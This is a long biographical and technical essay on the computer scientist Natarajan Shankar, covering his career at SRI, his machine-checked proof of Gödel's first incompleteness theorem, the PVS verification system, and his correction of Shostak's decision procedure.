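# The Career and Work of Natarajan Shankar

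## Shankar's education, posts and honours

Natarajan Shankar is a computer scientist at SRI International, a nonprofit research institute in Menlo Park, California. He works on formal verification, which uses computer-checked mathematical proofs to show that a design or program has a stated property. As a doctoral student in the 1980s, he used a computer to check a proof of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, one of the best-known results in modern logic. He then built PVS, the Prototype Verification System, with his SRI colleagues Sam Owre and John Rushby. Researchers at NASA and elsewhere use it to prove that algorithms behave as intended. He also works on assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system meets stated claims in a given environment.

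This work matters to people who need a guarantee about software too complex to test in full, such as the code in an aircraft or a medical device. For decades they were a small group, and most programmers thought verification impractical. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, describes a sharp rise in interest over the last two years and names AI coding as the main cause. AI agents write programs that their users do not fully understand, so users need another reason to trust those programs. The agents also make verification faster. If writing code becomes very cheap, Gavran argues, the remaining gains lie in making sure it is correct. Most of the methods in Shankar's work are much older than these agents.

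### Formal verification in a small example

A car park has ten spaces and a counter at the gate. When a car arrives, if the counter is below ten, the gate opens and adds one. When a car leaves, the gate subtracts one if the counter is above zero. The owner wants to be sure that the counter never goes above ten.

A tester would run some arrivals and departures through the gate and watch the counter, but however long the testing went on, some sequences would remain untried. Rushby illustrates this with school algebra in *Opportunities for Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*. Working out that 5×5 − 3×3 equals (5 − 3)×(5 + 3) checks only one case of the identity x² − y² = (x − y)(x + y), which covers every x and y.

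The gate has a proof of the same general kind. Write *c* for the number of spaces and *n* for the counter. The claim is that 0 ≤ *n* ≤ *c* at all times, and the proof goes by induction:

- At the start *n* = 0, so the claim holds.
- Suppose the claim holds now and a car arrives. The gate changes *n* to *n* + 1 only if *n* < *c*, and for whole numbers *n* < *c* implies *n* + 1 ≤ *c*. The claim still holds.
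- Suppose the claim holds now and a car leaves. The gate changes *n* to *n* − 1 only if *n* > 0, so the new value is at least 0. The claim still holds.

Nothing else changes the counter, so the claim always holds, regardless of the order of arrivals and departures or the size of the car park.

A theorem prover is a program that checks proofs like this one and finds some of their steps itself. Interactive theorem provers, in which a person guides the argument, are also called proof assistants. The user states the claim and asks for induction, the prover sets out the cases, and the proof is unfinished until every case is proved. This catches slips that a human reader would miss. For instance, if the counter could hold fractions, the arrival case would fail because an arrival could take the counter from 9.5, which is below 10, to 10.5, which is above it.

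It is tedious to explain to a computer thousands of times that *n* < *c* implies *n* + 1 ≤ *c*. A decision procedure, an algorithm that always settles whether a formula of a given kind is valid, can handle such steps. One exists for whole-number formulas that use only addition, comparison and the logical connectives, so a prover with that procedure built in can prove the arrival case without help. The restriction to a given kind of formula is essential, because no algorithm can settle all formulas about whole numbers once they may multiply one unknown by another.

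Correctness proofs overwhelm people with the number of steps, cases and side conditions, and seldom with mathematical depth, as the Computer-Aided Verification conference explained when it gave PVS its annual award (CAV 2012). Decision procedures matter so much in practice because a real system may have thousands of cases as dull as the ones above.

A model checker is a program that checks whether every possible behaviour of a system model has a stated property. Suppose the car park gets a second entrance, and each gate first reads the counter, then admits a car and adds one. Starting from the empty car park, the model checker follows every possible order of events and keeps track of the situations it has already covered. With ten spaces there are only a few dozen situations, so the search quickly finds an error. When the counter is at nine, both gates can read it before either adds one.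 Both then admit a car, and the counter reaches eleven. The model checker prints that sequence of events so the designer can see what to fix. A tester might run the two gates for weeks without triggering this sequence.

In this basic form, the model checker has covered only a car park with ten spaces. The induction covered every size, but somebody had to find the argument. Helwer (2026), in *The changing role of finite-state model checking*, describes the traditional trade-off in rough numbers: a full proof gives complete confidence, while model checking gives perhaps 80 per cent of the confidence for 20 per cent of the effort. Helwer suspects that this trade-off no longer holds. Automated proving improved so much in the summer of 2026 that a team can now pay for a decent chance of getting a machine-written correctness proof. People cannot follow such a proof, but Helwer considers that only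 a minor drawback for anyone who trusts the program that checks it.

Proofs and model checkers both analyse a model, and their guarantees cover only that model. Dutertre, Rushby and colleagues (2008), in *Formal Verification and Automated Testing for Diagnostic and Monitoring Systems*, write that formal methods can examine all possible circumstances "within a given scope". This qualification matters because if a car park's sensor misses a motorcycle, the car park can overfill even though the proof about its counter is correct.

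### Education and posts

Shankar received a B.Tech in electrical engineering from the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras in 1980 and a PhD in computer science from the University of Texas at Austin in 1986, according to his home page, *Natarajan Shankar*. His doctoral advisers were Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who created the Boyer-Moore theorem prover, and he used their prover to check Gödel's theorem. Cambridge University Press published his thesis in 1994 as *Metamathematics, Machines, and Gödel's Proof*.

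Shankar was a research associate at Stanford University from 1986 to 1988. He joined SRI's Computer Science Laboratory in 1989 and has worked there since. In *Natarajan Shankar*, SRI gives his present title as Distinguished Senior Scientist and describes his research as ranging from the foundations of logic and programming to software development and system certification. Older SRI pages still online list him as Staff Scientist or Principal Scientist.

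Shankar holds a senior research position. Rushby heads the laboratory's formal methods programme, according to SRI's page on *Formal Methods and Dependable Systems*. SAL, short for Symbolic Analysis Laboratory, is SRI's language and set of model checkers for state-transition systems. Shankar and six others wrote a 2004 paper about its second version, which SRI lists among its formal methods papers. A circulating claim that he leads a "Symbolic Analysis Laboratory" at SRI seems to come from mistaking this software for a laboratory. By SRI's own count, his division has four laboratories: the AI Center, the STAR Lab, the Center for Vision Technologies and the Computer Science Lab.

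He also taught a course called "Little Engines of Proof" in the autumn of 2003. SRI runs a yearly summer school for graduate students and young researchers. At the *Fifteenth Summer School on Formal Techniques* (2026), in May, he and his SRI colleague Stéphane Graham-Lengrand taught the two-day opening course, "Speaking Logic", on using logic to state claims precisely and prove them. A week of lectures by visitors followed, including a series on PVS by César Muñoz, who leads the formal methods team at NASA's Langley Research Center.

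### The laboratory and its people

The Computer Science Laboratory studies systems too large or intricate for ordinary testing and simulation to cover, and it builds tools to analyse them. Its work on formal methods began before Shankar's career. SRI's *Formal Methods Program* (2025), a slide history arranged by decade, starts in the 1970s with SIFT, a design that kept a computer running correctly when some of its parts failed, and with Byzantine agreement, the problem of getting a group of computers to agree when some of them send false or conflicting messages. The 1970s list also includes the Boyer-Moore prover, so the laboratory had already contributed to the tool Shankar used for his thesis when he came to SRI from Stanford in 1989.

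Rushby was in charge of the laboratory when Shankar arrived. An Englishman with a doctorate from Newcastle, he had come to SRI in 1983 and was the laboratory's acting director from 1986 to 1990, according to his *John Rushby*. He is interested in critical systems, whose failure would endanger safety or security, and values formal methods mainly because they let engineers build mathematical models and analyse them by computer. Owre, the third member of the PVS team, was still in the formal methods group with Rushby and Shankar in May 2025, more than thirty years after the first paper on the system.

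Harald Rueß, Bruno Dutertre and Leonardo de Moura appear repeatedly in connection with Shankar's work. All three worked at SRI on decision procedures and on SMT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula involving arithmetic, arrays and other theories can be satisfied. SRI's own solver is Yices. In 2021 CAV honoured 21 people for founding the theory and practice of SMT solving, including these three but not Shankar. Of the three, only Dutertre was still at SRI by then; de Moura had gone to Microsoft Research and Rueß to fortiss, a research institute in Munich. Rueß has since returned, and SRI's slides show him in the 2025 group of nine.

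### Honours

SRI made Shankar a Fellow in 2009. SRI calls the fellowship its highest technical honour for individuals and gives it for "sustained and exceptional" contributions to problems that matter to its clients and to society. Rushby is also a Fellow.

Shankar, Owre and Rushby received the CAV Award on 11 July 2012, at the conference's meeting in Berkeley, and shared the $10,000 prize for developing PVS. The award committee singled out the system's "early emphasis on integrated decision procedures and user friendliness" and credited it with speeding up the use of proof assistants on real verification problems. In the car park example, "integrated" means that the prover itself calls the procedure that closes the arrival case, so the user never has to leave the proof. According to CAV's announcement, much verification research favoured model checking when PVS was being developed, and most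 builders of proof assistants cared more about soundness (that the prover never accepts a false theorem) than about speed or ease of use.

Accounts differ on how much of PVS is Shankar's work. SRI's biography describes him as "responsible for the creation" of the system and mentions nobody else. CAV gave the prize to three people without ranking them. Rushby, one of the three, writes that Owre and Shankar "primarily constructed" it. His account is the most believable, because he was there and it reduces his own share of the credit. If he is right, Shankar was one of two principal builders, and SRI's biography gives him too much credit.

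Shankar was the sole recipient of the 2022 Herbrand Award. CADE, the organisation behind the International Conference on Automated Deduction, set up the award in 1992 for exceptional contributions to automated reasoning. Boyer and Moore each received it in 1999 for their work on automating induction. The citation, which also appears in FLoC's *Awards* (2022), describes Shankar's work as "highly influential" and lists three areas: the formalization of proofs, which covers the Gödel thesis; the cooperation of interactive theorem proving with decision procedures, which is the central idea of PVS; and applications to verification. The citation does not name PVS or any other system, so it does not show how the committee divided the credit for joint work.

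Shankar's most recent honour is a fellowship of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, which has more than 100,000 members. ACM announced its 2025 class of 71 fellows in January 2026. According to SRI, it chose Shankar for contributions to automated reasoning, mechanized metatheory, formalized mathematics, formal methods and system assurance. Mechanized metatheory is the use of a computer to check proofs of theorems about a formal logic itself, such as theorems about what can be proved in it. Gödel's theorem is the obvious example. The CAV and Herbrand citations don't mention system assurance, the subject of his work on evidence for safety.

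## The machine-checked proof of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem

Boyer and Moore suggested that Shankar try their prover on metamathematics, that is, on theorems about formal logics, and this project became his thesis. Shankar designed the proofs, and in *Towards Mechanical Metamathematics* (1985) he credits Boyer and Moore with the idea and with much troubleshooting.

### The theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Kurt Gödel published his first incompleteness theorem in 1931, and J. Barkley Rosser improved it in 1936. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, the improved version states that any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that its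 language contains statements the system can neither prove nor disprove. The argument also shows how to construct such a statement.

Rosser weakened the assumption in Gödel's theorem from ω-consistency to consistency. A system is ω-inconsistent if it proves that some number has a property but also proves of each number, 0, 1, 2 and so on, that it lacks that property. Such a system can still be consistent, meaning that it never proves both a sentence and its negation, but Gödel's original theorem does not apply to it.

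In *The Statement of the Incompleteness Theorem*, the second chapter of his book, Shankar (1994) proves Rosser's version of the theorem for a single system called Z2, which he took from the logician Paul Cohen. Z2 is a theory of the hereditarily finite sets, finite sets whose members are also finite sets, and so on down to the empty set. Lawrence Paulson, a Cambridge computer scientist who later mechanized both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, writes in *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* that Z2 is as strong as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers.

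The outline of Gödel's argument fits on a page, but the details are almost all about symbols: what counts as a formula, what happens when one expression replaces another inside it, and which sequences of formulas are proofs. Paulson (2014), in *A Machine-Assisted Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, distinguishes three levels of work. One can argue for a sentence informally, derive it line by line in a formal calculus, or derive in that calculus a coded statement that the sentence has a proof. Each level takes far more effort than the last, though most of the extra work is clerical. Many textbooks avoid this work by appealing to Church's thesis, the principle that a formal definition of computation covers every clearly mechanical procedure, but a proof checked by a theorem prover has to supply the procedure itself.

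### The Boyer-Moore prover

Lisp is a programming language whose data are nested lists. In the Boyer-Moore logic, every statement is a Lisp expression, and a theorem is an expression that never evaluates to false, whatever values its variables take. The logic has no quantifiers, so users cannot write "there exists" directly. They can define new functions, but only if some measure of the inputs shrinks with each recursive call. This ensures that every function terminates and that new definitions cannot make the logic inconsistent.

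One of the prover's early successes was proving that joining lists is associative. Joining *a* and *b* first, then adding *c* to the end, gives the same list as joining *b* and *c* first, then putting *a* in front. The function that joins two lists works through the first list one element at a time, and the prover can base its induction on that recursion. It proves the claim for an empty *a*, then shows that the claim still holds when an element is added to *a*. Its other built-in techniques include rewriting and decision procedures for arithmetic (Boyer and Moore 1990, *A Theorem Prover for a Computational Logic*).

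The user cannot step in once a proof attempt has begun. If it fails, the user reads the prover's running commentary, works out which fact was missing and states it as a separate lemma. Once proved, each lemma becomes a rewrite rule for the prover to use. The user can also suggest an induction or disable a definition that would make the formulas too long. To prove a deep theorem, the user therefore has to break the argument into hundreds of lemmas, each small enough for the prover to handle.

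### Formulas and proofs as Lisp objects

Shankar's first task was to turn the formulas of the logic into Lisp data. Take the formula ¬∃x₁ ¬(x₁ = x₂), which means that no x₁ differs from x₂, or in other words that everything equals x₂. A variable becomes a pair of the letter X and a number, which can be written (X 1), and each logical symbol becomes a word at the head of a list:

`(NOT (FORSOME (X 1) (NOT (EQUAL (X 1) (X 2)))))`

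A Lisp function called FORMULA checks such a list from the outside in. It requires one formula after NOT, a variable and a formula after FORSOME, and two terms after EQUAL.

Substituting one variable for another can accidentally change a formula's meaning. Replacing x₂ with x₃ in the example gives "everything equals x₃", as expected. Replacing x₂ with x₁ gives "everything equals itself", a different claim, because the quantifier on x₁ has captured the new variable. One axiom of the logic allows the step from "A holds of this term" to "A holds of something". If the checker permitted capture, that axiom would lead from "everything equals itself", which is true, to "there is something that everything equals", and the checker would have accepted a proof that only one thing exists. Shankar's function FREE-FOR prevents this. It collects the quantified variables that govern the places where the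 new term will go, and rejects the substitution if any of them occurs free in that term. Shankar calls substitution the easiest operation in a formal system to get wrong, and later experience supports him. Paulson quotes John Harrison, who wrote the prover HOL Light, as finding that almost all implementation bugs in that family of provers involved renaming variables.

A proof is also a list, which records whether the last step is an axiom or a rule, which one it is, what the step concludes, and the smaller proofs that lead up to it. The checker, PRF, works back through this list. Shankar took the logic from a textbook by Joseph Shoenfield. It has five kinds of axiom and five rules, and Z2 adds axioms about sets.

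Since the Boyer-Moore logic cannot express "there exists a proof of A", Shankar wrote programs that construct proofs and had the prover verify that the programs always succeed. For example, one program turns a proof of A ∨ B into a proof of B ∨ A. It uses the "cut" rule, which derives B ∨ C from A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ C. When C is A, the second premise is ¬A ∨ A, which is an axiom, and the rule gives B ∨ A. The prover confirmed that PRF accepts the resulting proof for any A and B, so Shankar could then swap the two sides of an "or" without looking at the steps again.

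### The tautology theorem

A tautology is a formula that is true whatever truth values its parts have. The tautology theorem states that every tautology is provable in the logic. Mathematicians use tautologies constantly and rarely notice them, but deriving one from Shoenfield's five rules can take many lines.

Shankar wrote a tautology-checker that breaks a formula into smaller cases. For example, it splits ¬(*p* ∨ *q*) ∨ (*q* ∨ *p*), which means "if *p* or *q*, then *q* or *p*", into two lists of alternatives, {¬*p*, *q*, *p*} and {¬*q*, *q*, *p*}. Each list contains a statement and its negation, so the formula is a tautology. A second program reverses these splits to build a formal proof of the formula. It starts from the axioms ¬*p* ∨ *p* and ¬*q* ∨ *q*, adds the missing alternatives and combines the results. The prover verified that the second program succeeds on every formula the checker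 accepts, and that the checker accepts exactly those formulas that are true in every row of their truth tables.

This approach saves time because the second program never has to run. Edinburgh LCF, a well-known prover of the 1970s, expanded every derived step into basic ones and checked them each time. Shankar could skip the expansion because he had proved that it would always work. On one formula, the tautology-checker took 0.1 seconds, while constructing and checking the full proof took 12 minutes, a ratio of about 7,000. He warned against making too much of this ratio, because his proof-checker was inefficient. On simpler examples the ratio was between 100 and 600.

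The theorem was also less convenient than Shankar had hoped, because his later arguments concerned formulas such as ¬A ∨ A for an arbitrary A, while the tautology-checker needed a specific formula. He solved this with another lemma that translated the question into the Boyer-Moore logic, where the prover's own tautology-checking could settle it.

The tautology theorem took about 200 definitions and lemmas. Shankar spent around four weeks writing them out before he used the prover and another three or four weeks verifying them with it.

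### The interpreter and the undecidable sentence

To construct a sentence about provability in Z2, Shankar had to express "this list is a valid proof" in the language of Z2, which can refer only to sets. Gödel had solved the same problem in arithmetic by coding formulas as numbers and defining each operation on them separately. Shankar instead wrote an interpreter for Lisp, a program that takes a Lisp expression as data and computes its value, and proved that it is representable in Z2. This means that a Z2 formula describes the interpreter in such a way that, whenever the interpreter returns a value, Z2 can prove that it returns that value and no other. Any procedure he could write in Lisp, including the proof-checker, then had a Z2 formula describing it, so he did not have to repeat the work for each procedure. Paulson (2021), in *Do Gödel's incompleteness theorems matter?*, calls this step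 "a tremendous technical feat".

Shankar (1994) describes the rest of the construction in *The Undecidable Sentence*. He assigns a different whole number to every Z2 proof, which puts the proofs in order. A Lisp function called Theorem then takes a formula and goes through the proofs one by one. It returns T if it finds a proof of the formula first and F if it finds a proof of the negation first. If neither exists, it searches forever.

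The sentence U states that Theorem returns F when applied to U. A sentence cannot contain a copy of itself, so logicians construct U indirectly. They start with a formula B(*x*), which states that Theorem returns F on the formula obtained by inserting the code of *x* into *x* itself. Inserting the code of B into B produces U, which therefore states that Theorem returns F on the result of that insertion, U itself.

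Suppose that Z2 is consistent and proves U. Then it doesn't prove the negation of U, so the search finds a proof of U and returns T. By representability, Z2 proves that the search returns T and therefore disproves that it returns F. But U states that the search returns F, so Z2 also disproves U, which contradicts its consistency.

Suppose instead that Z2 disproves U. Then the search finds the disproof and returns F. Z2 can also prove that the search returns F, so it proves U, again a contradiction. A consistent Z2 therefore neither proves nor disproves U.

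The race between proofs and disproofs lets Shankar assume only consistency. Gödel's sentence states that it has no proof. A system that disproved it would be proving that a proof exists somewhere among infinitely many candidates, and consistency alone does not rule out proving this falsely. In Shankar's version, any proof or disproof of U stops the search after finitely many steps, and Z2 can reproduce a finite computation exactly.

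### What the proof established

The computer checked that if Z2 proves or disproves U, it does both. Z2 is therefore incomplete if it is consistent, which Shankar did not prove. His result is about Z2, although the method would work for many other systems. The result does not include Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

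Shankar's project does not contradict Gödel's theorem, though people sometimes take the theorem to mean that machines cannot formalize mathematics. Paulson answers that mathematicians evidently have formalized it. Shankar's proof is in the Boyer-Moore logic, not Z2, so it does not require Z2 to prove its own undecidable sentence. Shankar (1994, *Introduction*) explains that Church and Turing ruled out a general machine for discovering proofs, but checking an existing proof is far easier.

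The full proof needed 1,741 lemmas, according to Moore (2015), in *Machines Reasoning About Machines*. For comparison, Moore gives 348 for Gauss's law of quadratic reciprocity, a classic of number theory that another user of the prover had checked, and 18 for the undecidability of the halting problem. Paulson puts the length at 20,000 lines, citing Shankar's book. The time it took is less certain. A reader of the book who wrote to a logic mailing list as vznuri (2001), in *shankar book, questions on g"odel's result + recursion*, remembered a figure of 18 months. Anyone can still examine the work itself, because the University of Texas at Austin's *Some Examples of Nqthm-1992 Use* links to the input and the prover's output. (Nqthm is another name for the Boyer-Moore prover.)

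### The Church-Rosser theorem

Shankar had already used the prover on the Church-Rosser theorem, a well-known result about the lambda calculus. The lambda calculus is a small formal language in which everything is a function and computing means substituting arguments into functions. The theorem states that if one expression can reduce to two different results, further steps can bring both to a common result. Arithmetic has a similar property. To square 2 + 3, one can add first and get 5 × 5, or write out (2 + 3) × (2 + 3) and add afterwards, and both methods give 25.

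Logicians took more than thirty years to get from stating the Church-Rosser theorem to a proof that they widely accepted. Shankar (1985), in *A Mechanical Proof of the Church-Rosser Theorem*, followed that proof, which is by William Tait and Per Martin-Löf. Two single steps from the same expression cannot always meet after one more step each, because one side may need two steps, one nested inside the other. The proof therefore defines a larger move, a "walk", which may perform nested steps together as long as the inner one comes first. Two walks from the same expression can always meet after one more walk each. Any longer computation is a chain of walks, so applying this result repeatedly shows that two longer computations from the same expression can also meet.

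For part of his proof of the Church-Rosser theorem, Shankar replaced variable names with numbers, a notation due to the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn. Each number shows which enclosing function a variable belongs to, so names cannot clash. This was the first machine-checked proof of the theorem, and the *Journal of the ACM* published it as *A mechanical proof of the Church-Rosser theorem* (Shankar, 1988).

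### The objection that proofs need readers

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published a widely read attack on program verification. According to the summary in Shankar (1994), *Conclusions*, they argued that mathematicians come to trust a proof through a social process, in which they read it closely because it interests them and so find its errors. They thought proofs about computer programs were unlikely to attract that interest and so would not get the same scrutiny. They also doubted that machine help could ever make such verification feasible or illuminating.

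Shankar grants that the arguments have weight and that the social process still matters when a machine has checked the proof, but he disagrees about what proofs are for. He argues that they are not a way of reaching certainty, and quotes the philosopher Imre Lakatos, for whom the virtue of a logical proof is that "it suggests doubts". Writing an argument out formally exposes its weak points and isolates the assumptions it depends on.

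Shankar's own work partly supports this reply by showing that checking a long and difficult proof by machine was feasible by 1986. In formalizing Shoenfield's account of the tautology theorem, he found no mistakes but did find a few small gaps that readers had missed. The history of the Church-Rosser theorem also shows the risk of relying on readers alone. Max Newman published a generalization of the theorem, and Haskell Curry generalized it further. Another logician later noticed that neither result implied the original theorem.

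But Gödel's theorem is a poor test of the claim about programs, because its proof is among the most closely read in mathematics. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were worried about proofs that nobody wants to read, and Shankar said little in his reply about who would read those.

Machine checking also relies on the social process because people have to trust the prover. Shankar defended the Boyer-Moore prover as widely used, well tested and well documented. Paulson makes a similar case for Isabelle, the prover he used, citing its reputation and its hundreds of users. These are social reasons, though they concern one program instead of every proof it checks. Some later work reduces how much people have to trust. Moore describes Milawa, Jared Davis's prover, which has a very simple proof-checker at its core. Once that checker has accepted a proof that the more powerful layers above it are correct,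 those layers no longer need to spell out every step. This resembles Shankar's 1985 plan for extending a simple checker.

### Later mechanizations

Paulson lists Shankar as the first to mechanize the incompleteness theorem, in 1986, a date he calls surprisingly early. Nobody else did so for eighteen years. In his 2021 essay, Paulson also describes the theorem as the first deep, substantial mathematical proof formalized by machine. Depth is a matter of taste, and Shankar had already called the Church-Rosser theorem deep a year before the Gödel proof. But his priority for Gödel's theorem is clear, and Paulson is a good judge of the difficulty because he did the same work himself, with much better tools.

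Two more versions appeared in 2004. Russell O'Connor used the prover Coq and worked in Peano arithmetic. His result was more general than Shankar's, since it also covered systems with infinitely many additional axioms. But he had severe trouble with substitution, and one group of lemmas about it took 1,900 lines. He also had to show that each of his coding functions belonged to a restricted class of computable functions, repeated work that Shankar's interpreter had avoided. The other version, by Harrison, used HOL Light. Paulson counts 47,000 lines for O'Connor's proof and 4,400 for Harrison's, but considers such comparisons almost meaningless because the systems and methods differ so much.

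Paulson produced the first machine-checked proof of the second theorem. Unlike the first theorem, it requires showing that the system itself proves, for each sentence in a certain class, that if the sentence is true, it has a proof. This step requires long derivations inside the formal calculus. His proof of both theorems took under 12,400 lines and about a year of the time left over from his other duties. Like Shankar, he worked with hereditarily finite sets, which avoided the number theory that coding in arithmetic requires. He also found errors and a significant gap in the detailed published proof he was following.

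In *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem*, Palalansoukî (2024) announced a proof of the second theorem in Lean, a more recent prover. It covers every consistent theory that includes a modest fragment of arithmetic and whose axioms have a suitably simple definition, whereas Paulson's version covers only his set theory with at most one extra true axiom. In *An Abstract Formalization of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, Popescu and Traytel (2026) use Isabelle to work out which properties a logic must have for the theorems to apply. This lets them compare different routes to the theorems, including Rosser's version of the first and the approach Paulson followed.

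## PVS, its decision procedures, SAL and Yices

At SRI, Shankar went from using a theorem prover to building one. According to Rushby's *PVS, SAL, and the ToolBus*, SRI already had two verification systems, STP (1980) and Ehdm (1988), when it first released PVS in 1993. In *Formal Verification for Fault-Tolerant Architectures* (1995), Owre, Rushby and colleagues trace the design of PVS to their work on a fault-tolerant computing platform for flight control and a commercial avionics processor. Owre and Shankar built most of the system. Friedrich von Henke, who had helped design Ehdm, also helped design PVS, though he did not share the CAV Award for it.

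### Types that carry conditions

PVS users write definitions and claims in typed higher-order logic. "Typed" means that every expression belongs to a declared set of values, such as the whole numbers. "Higher-order" means that functions can take other functions as inputs and that a claim can begin "for every function".

Division is awkward in such a logic because dividing by zero gives no value. PVS handles it with a predicate subtype, which consists of the members of a larger type that meet a stated condition. In their main example, Rushby, Owre and Shankar (1998), in *Subtypes for Specifications*, define the nonzero reals as the real numbers *x* with *x* ≠ 0. They then declare division as a function that takes a real number and a nonzero real number. Now suppose a user states this theorem:

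For all real *x* and *y*, if *x* ≠ *y*, then (*x* − *y*)/(*y* − *x*) = −1.

The type checker can establish only that the divisor, *y* − *x*, is a real number, so it generates a proof obligation: if *x* ≠ *y*, then *y* − *x* ≠ 0. This is easy to prove. The obligation includes *x* ≠ *y* because PVS reads a formula from left to right and requires the division to be defined only where the earlier conditions hold. If the user instead writes the logically equivalent "(*x* − *y*)/(*y* − *x*) = −1 or *x* = *y*", the obligation is to prove that *y* − *x* is never zero. That is false, so the user has to swap the two parts of the formula.

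The condition in a subtype can be any statement the language can express, so checking that a value belongs to the subtype can be as hard as proving any theorem. No algorithm can do that in every case, which makes type checking in PVS undecidable. Programming languages usually avoid the problem by allowing only types that a compiler can always check. In PVS, an algorithm checks the ordinary types, and the remaining conditions become obligations for the decision procedures or the user to prove. The user can postpone the proofs, but PVS keeps a list of the obligations and marks every theorem that depends on an unproved one as incomplete.

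The obligations also expose mistakes. Suppose a user declares a function that returns the largest member of any nonempty set of whole numbers. PVS requires a proof that such a function exists, which means proving that every nonempty set of whole numbers has a largest member. Infinite sets have none, so the proof fails and the user finds the error. If the user had stated the same property as an axiom, PVS would have accepted it, and any statement could then have been proved from the contradiction.

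Shankar did not invent predicate subtypes. Von Henke had brought them into Ehdm from an earlier notation called ANNA, and the designers of several other systems arrived at the idea independently. Hurd (2001), in *Predicate Subtyping with Predicate Sets*, argues that they complicate the core of the prover, and points out that PVS had had more soundness bugs than the rival prover HOL. Such a bug could let PVS accept a false theorem. Rushby's 2008 slides attribute few failed verifications to unsound deduction and most to wrong formalization, translation errors and bugs in language processing. He counts type checking as part of language processing, so his account is compatible with Hurd's criticism.

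### Proving a theorem in PVS

PVS displays each goal as a list of assumptions above a line and a list of possible conclusions below it. The goal holds if the assumptions together imply at least one of the conclusions. The user types a command, and PVS replaces the goal with one or more simpler goals that together imply the original. One command, `GRIND`, expands definitions, simplifies the result and calls the decision procedures. Users can also combine commands into their own strategies.

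In *PVS*, Shankar (1996) explains that decision procedures are meant to handle the tedious and obvious steps of a proof, while the user supplies the high-level ones. He could guide the Boyer-Moore prover only before a proof attempt began, whereas a PVS user can guide the proof at every step.

### The error in Shostak's method

Many real proof obligations combine arithmetic with uninterpreted functions, which are assumed only to give equal outputs for equal inputs. A technique called congruence closure handles such functions, but not arithmetic. It groups together all the expressions that must be equal. For example, if applying *f* three times to *x* gives *f*(*x*), then so does applying it five times.

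Greg Nelson and Derek Oppen published a way to combine such procedures in 1979. Each procedure works on its own part of the problem and shares any equalities it finds between variables. This can be slow, because the number of possible equalities grows with the square of the number of expressions. In 1984 Robert Shostak published a method meant to be faster, which keeps all the equalities in a single data structure. It applies to theories that have two programs, a canonizer and a solver. The canonizer rewrites equal expressions into the same form, so that *y* + *x* + *x* and *x* + *y* + *x* both become 2*x* + *y*. The solver isolates a variable, so that *y* + 1 = *x* becomes *x* = *y* + 1, and the method can then replace *x* with *y* + 1 everywhere.

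STP, Ehdm and PVS all used variants of Shostak's method, as did two systems from outside SRI, STeP and SVC. Rueß and Shankar (2001), in *Deconstructing Shostak*, showed that the original and every published variant were incomplete, meaning that they failed to prove some valid formulas. Their example has three assumptions:

1. *f*(*x* − 1) − 1 = *x* + 1
2. *f*(*y*) + 1 = *y* − 1
3. *y* + 1 = *x*

These assumptions cannot all be true. The third gives *x* − 1 = *y*, so *f*(*x* − 1) = *f*(*y*). By the first, *f*(*x* − 1) = *x* + 2, and by the second, *f*(*y*) = *y* − 2. Hence *x* = *y* − 4, which contradicts the third assumption, that *x* = *y* + 1.

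Shostak's method begins correctly. It solves the assumptions as *f*(*x* − 1) = *x* + 2, *f*(*y*) = *y* − 2 and *x* = *y* + 1, and derives that *f*(*x* − 1) and *f*(*y*) are equal. It then sets *x* + 2 equal to *y* − 2 and solves for *x*, which gives *x* = *y* − 4. But it already had a solution for *x* and should have used it to eliminate *x* first. The method never compares these two incompatible solutions, so it does not detect the contradiction.

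The corrected algorithm substitutes each new solution into everything it has stored. Once it has *x* = *y* + 1, it changes *x* + 2 to *y* + 3. The next equation is then *y* + 3 = *y* − 2, which the solver rejects as impossible.

A similar example makes the old method run forever. From *f*(*v*) = *v*, *f*(*u*) = *u* − 1 and *u* = *v*, it equates *v* with *v* + 1, then *v* + 1 with *v* + 2, and so on. The corrected algorithm creates no new expressions that could be merged this way. Each merger reduces the number of groups of expressions, so the process has to stop.

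Incompleteness did not endanger theorems already proved with these systems, because whatever Shostak's method proved did follow from the assumptions. Rueß and Shankar describe this property, soundness, as "reasonably straightforward". A PVS user would have lost time proving by hand a step that should have been automatic, or waiting for a procedure that never finished. The danger is greater when another program relies on a negative answer, because it would be wrong to take "no contradiction found" to mean that the three assumptions above could all hold.

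In *On Shostak's Decision Procedure for Combinations of Theories* (1996), Cyrluk, Lincoln and Shankar explained Shostak's method and made minor corrections, but their version was also incomplete and could run forever. Rueß and Shankar acknowledge this, and credit Clark Barrett, one of the developers of SVC, with prompting the new work and correcting several significant errors in their drafts.

The episode is relevant to De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's argument that proofs need interested readers. Researchers studied and implemented Shostak's method and published variants of it for well over a decade without noticing the flaws in the algorithm or its published proof. But it was also a reader's questions that led to the correction.

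This time, Jonathan Ford and Shankar checked the proof by machine. In *Formal Verification of a Combination Decision Procedure* (2002), they formalized the new arguments in PVS and found some gaps in the informal version. PVS had itself relied on the faulty method, but incompleteness can only make PVS fail to find a proof, so it gives no reason to doubt the proof that PVS accepted.

Shostak had also claimed that solvers for separate theories, such as arithmetic and lists, could be combined into one. In *Combining Shostak Theories*, Shankar and Rueß (2002) report that this fails, and they extend their algorithm to several theories while keeping the solvers separate. The key idea, naming the parts of an expression that belong to different theories, came from Shostak, who suggested it to Shankar by telephone in April 2001.

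### "Little Engines of Proof"

In *Little Engines of Proof*, an invited paper from the following year, Shankar (2002) argues that research on automated proof had gone wrong by looking for one uniform method to prove every kind of theorem. He mainly criticizes resolution, a rule that Alan Robinson introduced in the 1960s for searching for proofs in first-order logic. Because that logic can express almost any mathematical statement, people hoped that a general search would also find the proofs. Shankar replies that "stating a problem and solving it are two quite separate matters".

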